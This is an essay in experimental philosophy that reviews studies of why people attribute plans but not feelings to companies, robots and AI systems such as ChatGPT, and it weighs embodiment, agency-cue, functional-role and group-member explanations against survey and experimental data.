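This would explain the ratings if a sentence about a feeling sounds odd whenever that impression is missing. But nobody has shown that attributing feelings depends on such an impression while attributing plans doesn't. *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, where Arico first set out the model, gives some reason for doubt. People found it less strange to say that a company was upset when they were told what it was upset about, even though the added words made the company no more like a thing with eyes.

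A timed test could directly check whether people work out a company's plans slowly. If they do, then under a two-second limit they should take longer to agree that Acme intends to release a product than that Anna intends to go home, and some who would agree with more time should say no. They should deny that Acme feels pain as quickly as they deny that a lorry does. Brain scans by Jenkins and colleagues give a slight reason to expect the first prediction to fail, since they suggested that people think about a group's mind even without a prompt. However, a scan doesn't show how quickly somebody reached a thought.

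### A robot that shows the cues

Jimmy, the simple robot that finds coloured boxes, is a harder case for the model than Acme because he shows agent cues. He finds his way among the boxes and responds to instructions. *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009) reports that people without philosophical training agreed that Jimmy saw red but denied that he felt pain, and tended to deny that he felt anger too. In a later study, some participants read that Jimmy had a face with changing expressions, displayed on a monitor. Sytsma reports that people tended to deny that he felt pain with or without the face.

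These results would refute the model if agent cues led straight to judgements. Its defenders reply that the cues only dispose people to attribute feelings, and that slower reasoning can block this disposition. The participants had time to think, and everybody has heard that robots have no feelings. Adleberg gives the example of R2-D2, the beeping robot from *Star Wars*, in a coffee shop. A customer may feel strongly that R2-D2 is an agent, then recognise it as a robot, remember that robots are mechanisms and conclude that it isn't conscious. A barista who had never heard of robots would probably think R2-D2 was conscious.

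Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2014), in *You, Robot*, argue that people think about robots with the same two processes they use for everything else. They draw on research in which people met real robots, from Roomba vacuum cleaners to humanoids. This suggests another reply, that reading about movement may not trigger a process that evolved to respond to movement. Participants in the Jimmy study read a story and saw a still picture, so they never watched him turn towards anyone.

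The overriding reply has difficulty explaining what people say about colour. If people's slower reasoning about robots stopped them attributing mental states in general, it should also have stopped them saying that Jimmy saw red. Fiala and colleagues accepted this consequence and argued that people don't really believe that he sees, citing their test that listed both "saw green" and "detected green". Sytsma objects that the saying about robots covers pain and emotion but not sight. He also adjusted their test, first making the sentences match and then moving "saw" to the top of the list, after which the share choosing it for Jimmy rose again. In a last study, with 127 participants, he removed "detected". A majority well above chance said that Jimmy saw the blue box, although they could have said only that he had located or identified it.

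In other studies, Sytsma and Machery tested whether reflection makes people less willing to say that Jimmy sees. They used three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, to measure how reflective people were. People's scores did not correlate with their answers about Jimmy. When the test came first, to put people in a reflective mood, most of those who got at least one question right still said that Jimmy saw blue. So did most of those who read the story from a very poor printout, which other research had found makes people think more carefully.

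Slow reasoning therefore seems to stop people from attributing pain to robots, but not sight, and the AGENCY model doesn't explain why. Sytsma suggests that people regard both colours and pains as qualities of things outside the mind. On this view, the red is on the box for Jimmy to see, but there is no pain in his metal arm for him to feel. If this is right, people deny pain to Jimmy because of what they think pain is and where it occurs. The same explanation would apply to Acme, which has no arm.

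Sytsma doesn't think any of this refutes the AGENCY model. He concludes that the model may be right about people's quick dispositions, while his findings with Machery concern their considered answers. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it limits how well the model can explain the reluctance about companies, because most of the evidence on companies consists of considered answers.

It also leaves the model needing tests it could fail. If defenders attribute every yes to the disposition and every no to people overriding it, no survey can count against them. But the model does make the risky prediction that people who can't reflect properly will ascribe more pain to a robot that shows agent cues, since overriding takes effort. They shouldn't ascribe more to a company or a sponge, because these trigger no disposition to override. If hurried people denied pain to a scurrying robot as often and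 as quickly as to a toaster, the model would be in serious difficulty.

Spatola and Chaminade (2022), in *Cognitive load increases anthropomorphism of humanoid robot*, found that people ascribed more human qualities to a humanoid robot when they had to attend to something else, though the effect depended on what the observers were trying to do. This is some evidence on the first prediction, as it fits the idea that people hold back a quick impression when they can. But human qualities include much besides feelings, and a humanoid has a humanlike body as well as agent cues, so the result could also support the embodiment explanation. A distracted person might agree more readily with anything, so the comparison with a company would be more informative.

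Nichols, who helped develop the model, later added to its concept of an agent. *The essence of mentalistic agents* argues that people treat this concept as essentialised, which usually means that they think a hidden inner nature makes a thing what it is. Just as a donkey painted with stripes isn't a zebra, a robot with eyes might not be a real agent. This would help explain why people override their first impression of Jimmy. It would also bring the model closer to the embodiment hypothesis, since what is inside a robot would matter more than the cues it shows.

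### Determinism and descriptions of mechanisms

Some of the most direct support for a link between agents and feelings comes from experiments that kept a machine's appearance and usual behaviour the same but varied what people were told about how it made decisions. Björnsson and Shepherd described a humanoid that behaves almost exactly like a person and fits easily into human society. Some participants read that its inner workings were deterministic, so the same inputs would always produce exactly the same behaviour. Others read that they were indeterministic, so the same inputs could lead to different behaviour. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the humanoid probably had a conscious mental life, meaning that it consciously saw colours, felt emotions and made decisions.

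The average was 2.54 for the deterministic humanoid and 4.17 for the other. The mention of decisions might have caused the difference, so a second study with 79 participants left it out and found averages of 2.71 and 3.98. Both humanoids had the same kind of body, so the embodiment hypothesis doesn't explain the gap.

A third study also asked about beliefs, choices and morality. The table gives the average agreement among the 152 participants who read about determinism or indeterminism.

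| Statement about the humanoid | Deterministic | Indeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| It has a conscious mental life | 3.08 | 3.71 |
| Its beliefs and desires explain what it does | 2.54 | 3.66 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 |
| It knows right from wrong | 2.64 | 3.41 |
| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 |
| It is morally responsible for what it does | 2.23 | 3.50 |

Every difference was significant, although the one for consciousness was now much smaller. Björnsson and Shepherd compared statistical models of which answers influenced which. The results favoured the view that determinism lowered ratings of consciousness indirectly, by making people doubt that the humanoid had things like free will, choice or moral knowledge. They conclude that the AGENCY model can explain considered answers as well as quick dispositions. They add that participants may have found the statements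 hard to follow, and that the answers may all reflect one general idea of agency.

This supports an extended version of the model more than the original. The two humanoids looked and responded alike, so they showed the same agent cues, and the original model predicts the same quick disposition towards both. The difference came from what people thought about free will and choice, which the model's minimal notion of an agent leaves out. A functionalist can also explain the result. A machine that would do exactly the same thing "again and again" sounds rigid, and participants may have doubted that it had states that work as joy and fear do in people.

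Ratings of the deterministic humanoid's beliefs and desires fell by 1.12 points, more than ratings of its consciousness did. When people saw the humanoid as less of an agent, they became less willing to attribute either kind of state to it. The statistical comparison suggested that doubts about its consciousness led people to doubt its beliefs, with no sign of influence in the other direction. But people attribute beliefs to companies like Acme while denying that they have feelings, so whatever lowered the humanoid's ratings can't be the only thing that lowers Acme's.

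Björnsson and Shepherd also varied whether participants read that scientists could usually predict the humanoid's behaviour and often get it to do what they wanted, or that they could do neither. In both versions, the scientists understood its mechanisms. The change made no reliable difference to ratings of consciousness in the first study (3.22 against 3.72) or in the third (3.56 against 3.38).

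That result bears on Adleberg's own argument that mechanistic descriptions, which explain what a system does by what its parts do, stop people from seeing minds. Adleberg thinks people class things as agents to make sense of behaviour they can't otherwise explain. Once they know how the parts produce the behaviour, they no longer need to class the system as an agent, and if they don't, they aren't inclined to see feelings in it. This would explain why readers deny consciousness to Block's nation of people linked by radio, because Block tells them at the start how the parts work. A reader who knew the nation only from talking to it might react quite differently.

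Adleberg cites a 2007 study by Nahmias, Coates and Kvaran, which found that people were less likely to ascribe free will and moral responsibility to characters when a story explained their behaviour through brain processes than when it mentioned thoughts and plans. Adleberg also cites work by Jack and colleagues, who scanned people thinking either about others' mental states or about mechanical puzzles, such as where a flare fired straight up from a moving snowmobile will land if the driver brakes. Brain regions that became more active in one task became less active in the other. It may therefore be hard to think of something as a mechanism and as a mind at the same time.

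Neither study measured judgments about consciousness, so the step to feelings is Adleberg's inference. The determinism studies make it more plausible, but the failed second change suggests that knowing scientists can predict a machine's behavior from its mechanisms isn't enough to make the machine look mindless. Perhaps readers have to follow the workings themselves, as they do with Block's nation.

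People can think of a company as a mechanism whose parts are its departments. If Adleberg is right, explaining how those departments work should make people less willing to say that the company is depressed. Sytsma and Machery came close to testing this with their story about the stockbroker, which explained Acme's warning system. The comparison with their earlier ratings is loose, but describing the mechanism seems to have made people more willing to ascribe depression, perhaps because they learned what the state would do.

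## Explaining the reluctance by the minds of the members

Unlike the parts of a machine, the parts of a company can have feelings. According to the fourth explanation, people are reluctant to say that Acme is upset about losing its lawsuit because they think of its upset lawyers instead.

The members' minds could cause this reluctance in two ways. A listener may take "Acme is upset" as a remark about the staff, which is the distributive reading, and so consider whether they are upset rather than whether Acme is. Or she may understand that the sentence is about Acme itself but think that the feelings belong to the staff and not to Acme, which is displacement. A reader who commented on *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* suggested that the members' mental states might "crowd out" those of the group. The reader thought this might explain why people could accept that a brain,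 which is a vast group of cells, has feelings while denying that a company does, since people don't think that a brain cell has feelings of its own.

### Whether the sentences are about Acme

Phelan and colleagues used pronouns to study whom people have in mind when they ascribe mental states to groups. Participants read sentences that made such ascriptions and replaced the group's name with a pronoun. "It" suggests one thing with a mind, and "they" suggests several people. Participants tended to choose the plural, as much for beliefs and intentions as for feelings.

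If people read the Acme sentences this way, a low rating for "Acme is feeling excruciating pain" means only that it sounded odd to say this of the employees when nobody had mentioned an accident. The rating wouldn't show whether people think a company itself could be in pain, as distinct from its staff, so it couldn't be evidence that they deny it pain because it has no body. This would remove one of the main supports for the embodiment hypothesis without showing that the hypothesis is false. The experiments on robots don't depend on how people read sentences about groups.

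However, a plural pronoun is only a rough guide to what a speaker is thinking. Many English speakers call a company "they" out of habit, and in "the police arrived and they surrounded the house", the pronoun is plural although no single officer surrounded it.

An experiment in *The Paradox of Group Mind*, by Cooley, Payne and colleagues, provides a better check. It asked 249 people to rate a small accounting firm, or someone who worked there, from −10 to 10. Some read about "an accounting company comprised of 15 people" and others about "15 people who compose the accounting company". If people always took statements about a group to be about its members, the two descriptions should have received the same ratings.

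| Participants rated … | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
|---|---|---|
| a company comprised of 15 people | 2.67 | 5.05 |
| 15 people who compose the company | 7.53 | 6.41 |
| one person from the company | 6.56 | 6.59 |

The wording affected ratings of feelings more than ratings of planning, and the effect on feelings was large, so many of those who rated the company can't simply have been rating fifteen accountants. Their ratings of its feelings also varied much more than ratings of the fifteen people's feelings (a standard deviation of 5.57, against 3.11). Perhaps some of them pictured the staff and others didn't.

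These ratings don't rule out a distributive reading of the Acme sentences, because they concern what the firm can feel. Anybody will agree that fifteen accountants can feel pain, but it is still strange to say that they are in pain now. Thinking of the members could therefore raise ratings of what the firm can feel without making a sentence about what it feels now sound any less strange.

People can also attribute considerable feeling to a company when its members are easy to imagine. In another experiment, Cooley and colleagues described a small, successful company that went bankrupt after hackers broke into its accounts. Participants rated its capacity for "experiencing pain and suffering" at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 89 when the description began with its 20 employees. Even the participants who read the first description were probably thinking of the company's owners or staff.

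### Competition between the group and its members

Displacement requires a trade-off in which the more mind people see in the members, the less they see in the group. The psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported such a trade-off in 2012. They asked 24 people to rate 20 groups, including McDonald's, the US Marine Corps, golf players and Facebook users. The more a group seemed to have a mind of its own, the less its average member did (a correlation of −0.60). People also saw more mind in groups that seemed close-knit, and less in the members of those groups.

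Waytz and Young then varied how close-knit the groups were. In one version of a story about a drama club, the members came from the same town, lived in the same house and had recently put on a play together. In another, they came from all over the world and had acted in different casts. Sixty-two people rated several clubs of each kind from 1 to 7. Another 25 watched films of fish swimming either in formation or in all directions.

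| | Mind of the group | Mind of the average member |
|---|---|---|
| Close-knit clubs | 4.48 | 5.43 |
| Loose clubs | 3.15 | 6.05 |
| Fish in formation | 4.72 | 2.52 |
| Fish swimming separately | 3.36 | 5.16 |

In *Lost in the crowd*, Morewedge, Chandler and colleagues (2013) focused on the members. They showed 84 commuters in Boston a picture of a sea creature, alone or with up to four others exactly like it. The more companions it had, the less mind the commuters saw in it. The number of animals alone doesn't explain this, because another 157 commuters saw more mind in a creature pictured with four others when those belonged to a different species (1.91 on a scale from 0 to 4) than when they belonged to its own (1.47).

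In one study, 66 students looked at a photograph of three male university employees and rated how well traits such as curiosity, ambition and jealousy described them. The ratings were lower when the men wore matching uniforms (41 out of 100) than when they wore their own clothes (48). Telling students that the men in their own clothes normally wore a uniform made little difference (47). The effect therefore seems to depend on seeing people who look alike, and people reading a sentence about Acme don't see anyone.

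All these experiments test the effect in the wrong direction to support this explanation. They made a group look more unified and found that its members seemed to have less mind. To explain people's reluctance to attribute feelings to Acme, an experiment would have to show that noticing the members' minds makes the group seem to have less mind. Waytz and Young's correlation could arise from that effect, but they also considered that unity might separately raise ratings of the group's mind and lower ratings of its members' minds.

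The studies also don't show that feelings in particular are subject to a trade-off, because of what the researchers meant by "mind". Waytz and Young told participants in their first study that it meant the capacity to make plans, have intentions and think for oneself, all of which people readily ascribe to companies. Morewedge and colleagues mostly averaged ratings of beliefs, desires, consciousness and intelligence in their experiments with sea creatures.

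### Displacement should affect beliefs too

Acme's lawyers have beliefs and plans as well as feelings. If their feelings displace Acme's, their beliefs ought to displace Acme's beliefs.

Suppose that people who ignored the members would give a company a rating of B for beliefs and F for feelings, and that thinking about the members lowers these ratings by b and f. The gap between the two ratings is then:

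(B − b) − (F − f) = (B − F) + (f − b)

If displacement lowers both ratings equally, f − b is zero, so the gap is just B − F and displacement contributes nothing to it. To explain why people accept that Acme has plans but not that it feels joy, the displacement account must give a reason why f is larger than b. The pronoun task doesn't provide one, since participants chose the plural equally often for both kinds of state.

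Tanibe, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, separated planning from feeling. They gave 117 students in Tokyo descriptions of a university club and a food manufacturer. In one version of the company, the departments worked together and everyone knew how their colleagues were getting on. In the other, each department went its own way. Participants rated how much the group had each of 22 mental capacities, then rated its individual members on the same capacities.

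| Effect of being close-knit | Perceived agency | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|
| On the group | higher | higher |
| On its members | lower in the club; probably lower in the company (p = 0.07) | no reliable change |

The trade-off appeared for planning but not for feeling, which suggests that b is above zero and f is close to zero. For the explanation to work, the reverse would have to be true. Tanibe and colleagues think the difference arises because people use the two kinds of judgement for different purposes. Somebody who wants to know who caused an event can stop looking after finding one agent, but any number of people and groups can suffer from the same event, as when a recession hurts both a company and its workers.

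Like the earlier researchers, they varied the group's unity rather than its members' feelings, so they didn't measure b and f directly. They also didn't eliminate the reluctance. Even the close-knit groups scored only about 3 out of 5 for feelings, and participants always rated the members higher. But if people had a limited amount of feeling to divide between a group and its members, their ratings of the members should have fallen as their ratings of the group rose, and there is no sign that this happened.

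### The chief executive's feelings

Displacement predicts that drawing attention to a particular person in a company who has feelings should make people less willing to ascribe feelings to the company. Tang and Gray, in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, found the reverse. They told participants about a metal manufacturer and showed them a photograph of either its headquarters or its chief executive. In a later experiment, participants read about a restaurant and saw either its logo or a photograph of a woman. Half of those who saw the woman were told that she was the chief executive, and the rest that she was a server.

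| What participants rated | Perceived experience | Perceived agency |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, headquarters shown | 3.58 | 5.26 |
| Manufacturer, chief executive shown | 4.11 | 5.16 |
| The chief executive himself | 5.52 | 5.60 |
| Restaurant, logo shown | 4.10 | 4.90 |
| Restaurant, server shown | 4.08 | 4.91 |
| Restaurant, chief executive shown | 4.73 | 4.99 |

A photograph of the chief executive made the company seem more capable of feeling but barely affected how well people thought it could plan. Participants asked to rate the man himself gave him a much higher score than the company received, so the others weren't simply rating him. People seem to count some of his feelings as the company's, whereas under displacement they would make it seem less capable of feeling.

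The server's photograph also bears on the other explanations. It showed the same face and body as the chief executive's, yet it didn't raise the restaurant's rating at all. If a face or a human body were enough to make people see feelings in an organisation, the photograph should have raised the rating. Apparently, people have to see the person as representing the organisation.

The effect is modest. In a follow-up with the restaurant, the first 200 or so participants showed no reliable difference in perceived experience, and Tang and Gray found one (4.29 against 3.89) only after increasing the sample to 601. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. However, the effect also appeared in a preregistered experiment with 668 people about a different company.

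They found a much larger difference when they described the chief executive's inner life. A technology firm scored 5.91 for experience when its chief executive was described as having a "depth of emotions" and 3.15 when he was described as an empty shell. Participants may have been rating the chief executive instead of the firm, because this time nobody rated him separately, and 5.91 is higher than the manufacturer's chief executive himself had scored.

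*Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports that people who had led companies were more willing than others to see companies as capable of feeling. They presumably also know more than most people about what a company's staff think and feel. If that knowledge made people less willing to attribute feelings to the company itself, executives should have been more reluctant than others to do so. But executives may identify with companies, or want others to sympathise with them, so this is weaker evidence than the photographs.

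### What might make feelings different

Defenders of the explanation could look for a reason why members' minds make people reluctant to ascribe feelings to a company but not plans. One possible reason is that a group can have a plan that none of its members has. Cooley and colleagues give the example of a committee choosing music for a fundraising event. Half of the members want classical music and half want heavy metal, so the committee settles on jazz. An observer can't ascribe the preference for jazz to any of the members, so they have to ascribe it to the committee. A committee doesn't seem able to have a mood that none of its members has, because it has procedures for reaching decisions but not for forming moods.

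There is good evidence for the first half of this idea. In one of their experiments on side effects, Michael and Szigeti told participants that every member of a company's board had personally opposed a harmful programme and tried to stop it, but that the board had adopted it anyway. About three-quarters still said that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. In a later experiment, participants also rated whether individual members had acted intentionally, and they gave dissenting members an average of 5.1 out of 8. Some of them evidently didn't accept that the members had nothing to do with the harm, so the first result is weaker evidence than it looks.

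People don't always separate a group's plans from its members' plans. Jenkins and colleagues point out that someone who wonders whether a country is hiding nuclear weapons may mainly be thinking about its leader.

Nobody seems to have tested the second half, about feelings. An experimenter could describe a board that made a disastrous decision, then publicly apologised, reversed it and changed its rules, although each director privately thought the decision had been right. If participants agreed that the board regretted the decision as readily as they agree that a board intended one, this defence of the explanation would fail. By "regretted" they might only mean that the board had changed its policy, so the experimenter would also have to ask whether the board felt regret.

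Another explanation fits the distributive reading better. Employees share plans because of their jobs, but each has their own moods. On a distributive reading, "Acme intends to release a new product" is roughly true of the staff, while "Acme is experiencing great joy" is true of a few employees at most. People should therefore ascribe a feeling to a group more readily when something has happened to all its members. This prediction fits Arico's finding that context helps sentences about groups, and the higher ratings that Tanibe and colleagues found for close-knit groups.

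One problem with this explanation is that many of Acme's employees have probably never heard of the product. If people can say that Acme intends to release it just because the managers do, it is unclear why they can't also say that Acme is overjoyed when the managers are. The natural answer is that managers can commit a company to a plan that other people then act on, but their joy doesn't commit anyone to anything. This is a good answer, but it explains the difference by what plans and feelings do, so it is a version of the functional-role explanation.

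A story about a gas leak would test this explanation. If everyone at Acme was in agony after the leak and people still found it odd to say that Acme was in agony, the uneven spread of feelings among the staff couldn't explain the oddness.

The most direct explanation is that people assume nothing made of beings with feelings can have feelings of its own. Knobe and Prinz favoured something close to this after their experiment with the enchanted chair. This principle would make f larger than b, but only because it applies to feelings and not to beliefs, which is the difference that needed explaining. The chief-executive studies don't support the principle, but they don't refute it either, since the companies' ratings stayed near the middle of the scale.

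The comment about brain cells suggests a way to test this explanation. Researchers could describe two groups with the same organisation and behaviour, but only one whose members have feelings. If people deny feelings to a group because its members have their own, they should ascribe more feeling to the group whose members have none. If people instead attribute the feelings of a group's representatives to the group, as Tang and Gray's results suggest, they should ascribe less feeling to that group.

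## What ratings of existing and imagined AI systems show

A chatbot has no members, so people who say it has no feelings can't be thinking of its members' feelings instead. Companies also lack features such as a body, a face and lifelike movement, which single AI systems combine in different ways. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body and moves about but has no face. A robot dog has all three features. A chatbot has none of them, but it answers when somebody writes to it. Surveys that compare such systems give some idea of which features make people more willing to attribute feelings to something.

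### Twenty-six entities on one scale

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States about 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. Each participant rated 13 of the 26, after seeing a picture and a two-sentence description of each. To measure perceived experience, the researchers asked how far the entity could experience "physical or emotional pain" and how far it could experience pleasure, then averaged the two answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured perceived agency with questions about planning and self-control.

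| Entity | Relevant features | Perceived experience |
|---|---|---|
| Plate | none | 3.64 |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | body, movement | 4.86 |
| ChatGPT | conversation | no reliable difference from a rock |
| Spot, a four-legged inspection robot | animal-shaped body, movement | no reliable difference from ChatGPT |
| Replika, a companion chatbot | conversation, virtual human body | slightly above ChatGPT |
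| Jennie, a robot puppy | animal-shaped body, face, response to touch | 16.87 |
| Corporation | members, plans | slightly above Jennie |
| Ant | living body | far above Jennie |
| Adult human | all of these except members | 96.93 |

"Slightly" here means a reliable difference of less than half a standard deviation.

Having a physical body apparently made little difference by itself, at least for people looking at pictures, since the robots didn't score well above the programs. Roomba got the lowest score of any AI system, just below two game-playing programs with no body. Sophia, a humanoid robot that makes speeches and facial expressions, didn't differ reliably from Replika, whose human body exists only on a screen.

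Jennie's score is the highest of any AI system, but each explanation can account for it. Jennie is shaped like an animal, as some versions of the embodiment hypothesis would require. The description includes realistic movements, facial expressions and responses to touch, which are the cues in the AGENCY model. Readers also learn that Jennie's makers designed it to give emotional support, so they could suppose that something inside the robot works the way affection does in a dog. Spot also has four legs and walks, yet it scored no higher than ChatGPT, so Jennie's advantage probably comes from its face, responses or purpose.

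By contrast, Jennie scored lowest among the AI systems on perceived agency, which includes planning (21.85). Cicero, a program that negotiates with and deceives human players in the board game Diplomacy, scored highest (39.42). Evidently people don't see more feeling in a machine just because it is a better strategist. Even the functional-role explanation doesn't imply that they should, since a program can win at Diplomacy without any state that works as pain or joy does.

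Ratings differed much less among machines than between machines and animals. Jennie's looks and responses raised its score about 12 points above Roomba's, but the ant scored far higher than Jennie even though it has no expression that most people could recognise. This fits the idea that people look for a living body when judging whether something has feelings. A functionalist can answer that ants flee, feed and defend their nest for their own ends, whereas readers know that engineers made Jennie react like a puppy.

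### A company above a robot dog

The embodiment hypothesis and the AGENCY model would both predict that Jennie ranks above the corporation, because Jennie has a body, eyes and lifelike motion and the corporation has none of these. The table shows the opposite order. The functional-role explanation fits this order better. Participants rated the corporation far above every AI system on perceived agency, and it is easy to imagine a company suffering a loss and changing course, whereas Jennie's description mentions no goals that could be frustrated.

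Participants may also have been thinking of the people who work for the company. The description called a corporation "a legal entity that is separate from its owners", which discourages readers from thinking of shareholders but not of staff. The question also covered emotional pain, which employees can feel. A minority reading it this way would be enough to raise the average. If 80% of participants rated the corporation 5 and the other 20% pictured its workers and rated it 70, the average would be 18, just above Jennie's. Ladak and colleagues released their data, so somebody could check whether the answers form two such clusters.

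Participants also thought it much worse to harm a corporation than to harm Jennie, and thought the corporation deserved much more moral concern, although they saw only slightly more feeling in it. That would make sense if they had imagined people losing their jobs. But they also gave a river far more moral concern than any AI system while seeing almost no feeling in it, so people can want to protect something for reasons unrelated to whether it or anyone in it feels pain.

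If some participants did picture the staff, then thinking about the company's members raised its rating, as the chief executive's photograph did in Tang and Gray's experiments. The displacement account predicts that the rating should fall.

The order could also reflect suspicion of machines. People may take a robot puppy's whimper for an imitation, whereas corporations aren't built to imitate animals. Jennie may therefore have been rated lower for seeming fake. If so, the comparison shows less about companies than it appears to, especially since both scored low.

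### A colleague called Emma

Existing robots are poor imitations of people, so they may get low ratings only because they don't do enough. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) asked about imaginary systems that nobody could distinguish from a human. They ran one main experiment and four supplementary ones, with 3,455 participants in total.

*A Future with Digital Minds?*, PRISM's podcast interview with Lucius Caviola, describes the main experiment. More than 1,000 Americans imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, on a one-hour video call. She was warm, a little shy at first, and talked about her life and dreams. Participants learned only afterwards that she was an AI. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma had "real feelings", and did the same for ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human. Other groups read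 versions that built on one another, mostly adding one feature at a time.

| What participants read | Average rating of Emma's feelings | What a rise would favour |
|---|---|---|
| She seems human on a video call | just above ChatGPT | (starting point) |
| All experts also agree that she feels | between ChatGPT and the ant | none of the four explanations in particular |
| Participants also see her daily for a year and grow close to her | still below the ant | the AGENCY model, weakly |
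| She is also an exact digital copy of a human brain | very slightly below the ant | the functional-role explanation |
| She also has a humanlike robot body | level with the ant | the embodiment hypothesis |
| She was a human friend until surgeons replaced her brain, cell by cell, with chips | above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee | a requirement that she was once human |

Caviola recalls average ratings of about 10 for ChatGPT, 45 for the ant and close to 100 for the human. On those rough figures, the four additions up to the robot body together raised Emma's rating by about 30 points, to less than half the human's.

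The result for the copied brain is the hardest to reconcile with the functional-role explanation. Ladak and Caviola told participants that the copy, Emma, simulated every neuron and connection, so some state of hers should do whatever joy does in a human brain. If people judged only by function, she should have scored about the same as a person. This is a problem for the extreme view that Phelan defends.

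Phelan could reply that participants didn't accept the description and may have pictured a clever machine that only approximates a brain. There is some evidence that people resist such descriptions. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, describes a study with Carter Allen in which participants read that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one. They still attributed only about half as much feeling to it. If people don't accept a plain statement that something can suffer, they may not accept that its brain works like theirs. But this reply doesn't explain why people find such claims so hard to believe of a machine when they readily accepted that a ghost could be angry.

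The robot body raised the rating without changing anything in Emma's simulated brain, so the embodiment hypothesis explains this step most naturally. Phelan's objection about abilities applies here too, since an Emma with arms can hug a colleague or flinch from a hot cup. Caviola also describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which Emma finally got a biological body with a chip in place of the brain. Her rating didn't rise at all, which makes it doubtful that participants wanted living tissue. Yet many participants said they denied her feelings because she lacked biological features. Perhaps they meant a biological brain, which would agree with Huebner's finding that people saw less pain and happiness in a human body with a computer inside.

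The ratings of Emma give the AGENCY model little support. On the video call she has eyes, natural movement and lively conversation, but participants rated her barely above ChatGPT. Defenders of the model can reply, as they do about the robot Jimmy, that participants only read about these cues and knew that she was a machine. Her higher ratings after a year of friendship fit the model to the extent that they come from more interaction, but they fit equally well with the idea that people don't like to think a friend feels nothing.

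None of the four explanations includes support from experts, but its effect suggests that some people who deny feelings to machines don't firmly believe that only living things can feel. Someone who did would have no reason to change her mind because philosophers and engineers disagreed. In the earlier version, the change was about five points. Caviola gives averages of 8.60 and 13.83 and states that the experts' view raised the rating, but he attaches the higher figure to the group that heard nothing from experts, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.

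The largest effect came from describing Emma as having once been human. Participants read that she had been a close friend since childhood, that chips had replaced her brain cells one by one, and that she said at each stage she felt the same. Ladak and Caviola's story also left her in her own living body, so it doesn't isolate the effect of her past. But the earlier experiment had found that a living body with a chip inside made no difference, which suggests that her past mattered more than her body. This gives some support to the idea that people attribute anger to ghosts partly because ghosts were once alive.

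The design doesn't show how much each feature would add alone. A body might have made more difference if no expert had vouched for Emma, or none if she had lacked a copied brain. The averages also combine very different ratings, since many people rated the more advanced versions of Emma very low and many rated them very high. In the earlier study, 44% said AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it possible. So an average close to the ant's need not mean that most people regard Emma as something like an ant. Some may apply a rule about living things while others judge her by what she does, in which case two of the explanations would each be right about different people.

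### An AI that pleads

Allen and Caviola also had participants interact with a real system. They instructed GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to present itself as able to suffer. In each of three rounds, participants could earn a few extra cents by pressing a button that "harmed" it. If they pressed the button, its replies described its pain at length and begged them to stop. Otherwise, its replies expressed relief.

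Caviola reports that the average rating of the AI's capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 out of 100 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Pleading is a large part of what pain makes people do, and it is also interactive behaviour, so both the functional-role explanation and the AGENCY model would predict some increase. But participants mostly regarded the pleading as pretence. A functionalist can say they saw the behaviour but doubted it had the usual cause.

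Participants' behaviour was less sceptical than their ratings. According to the PRISM interview, they pressed the harm button in only about 1.4 of the three rounds on average, giving up money to spare something that most of them rated at or near zero. This fits the idea that the pleading triggered a quick impression of suffering that they rejected on reflection. But participants tended to say that hurting it was simply wrong, or that they didn't want to be the sort of person who would do it. Their restraint may therefore reflect a dislike of acting cruelly, which doesn't require any impression that there is a victim.

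### How many people think current AI feels

Estimates of the share of Americans who think existing AI can feel range from 10% to 67%, depending largely on the question. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, asked about sentience, defined as the capacity to have positive and negative experiences. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 825 US adults in May 2024 for a probability. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) used a scale from "not at all" to "very much".

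| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthis and colleagues | Is ChatGPT sentient? | 10% yes |
| Anthis and colleagues | Is any existing AI sentient? | 20% yes |
| Dreksler and colleagues | How likely is it that AI has subjective experience now? | median 5%, mean 16% |
| Colombatto and Fleming | How far is ChatGPT capable of experience, from 0 to 100? | 67% above zero, median 16 |

The same opinions could produce all these figures. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT feels anything would say no if asked whether it is sentient, and 5% if asked for a probability. On a scale from 0 to 100, they might well choose 5 instead of 0, which would place them among the two-thirds who attribute some consciousness to it. The University of Waterloo announced Colombatto and Fleming's result with Colombatto's comment that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public.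 A median rating of 16 is too low to support that claim. The rating is also ambiguous, since it could mean a small chance that ChatGPT has rich experience or confidence that it has very faint experience.

Answers to questions about the future show a similar effect. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, the public gave a median probability of 60% that an AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100, the year in which Emma's story is set. Participants who judged a particular machine were much more doubtful. The survey question was about whether any such AI will exist, so respondents could imagine one they would find convincing. The survey's definition of subjective experience also included seeing and hearing, and people have been more willing to say that a robot sees than that it feels pain.

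Survey respondents who say a chatbot is conscious may not believe it. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind the statement, from strategic pretence to delusion. Some respondents may give the answer they think is expected, and others may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters.

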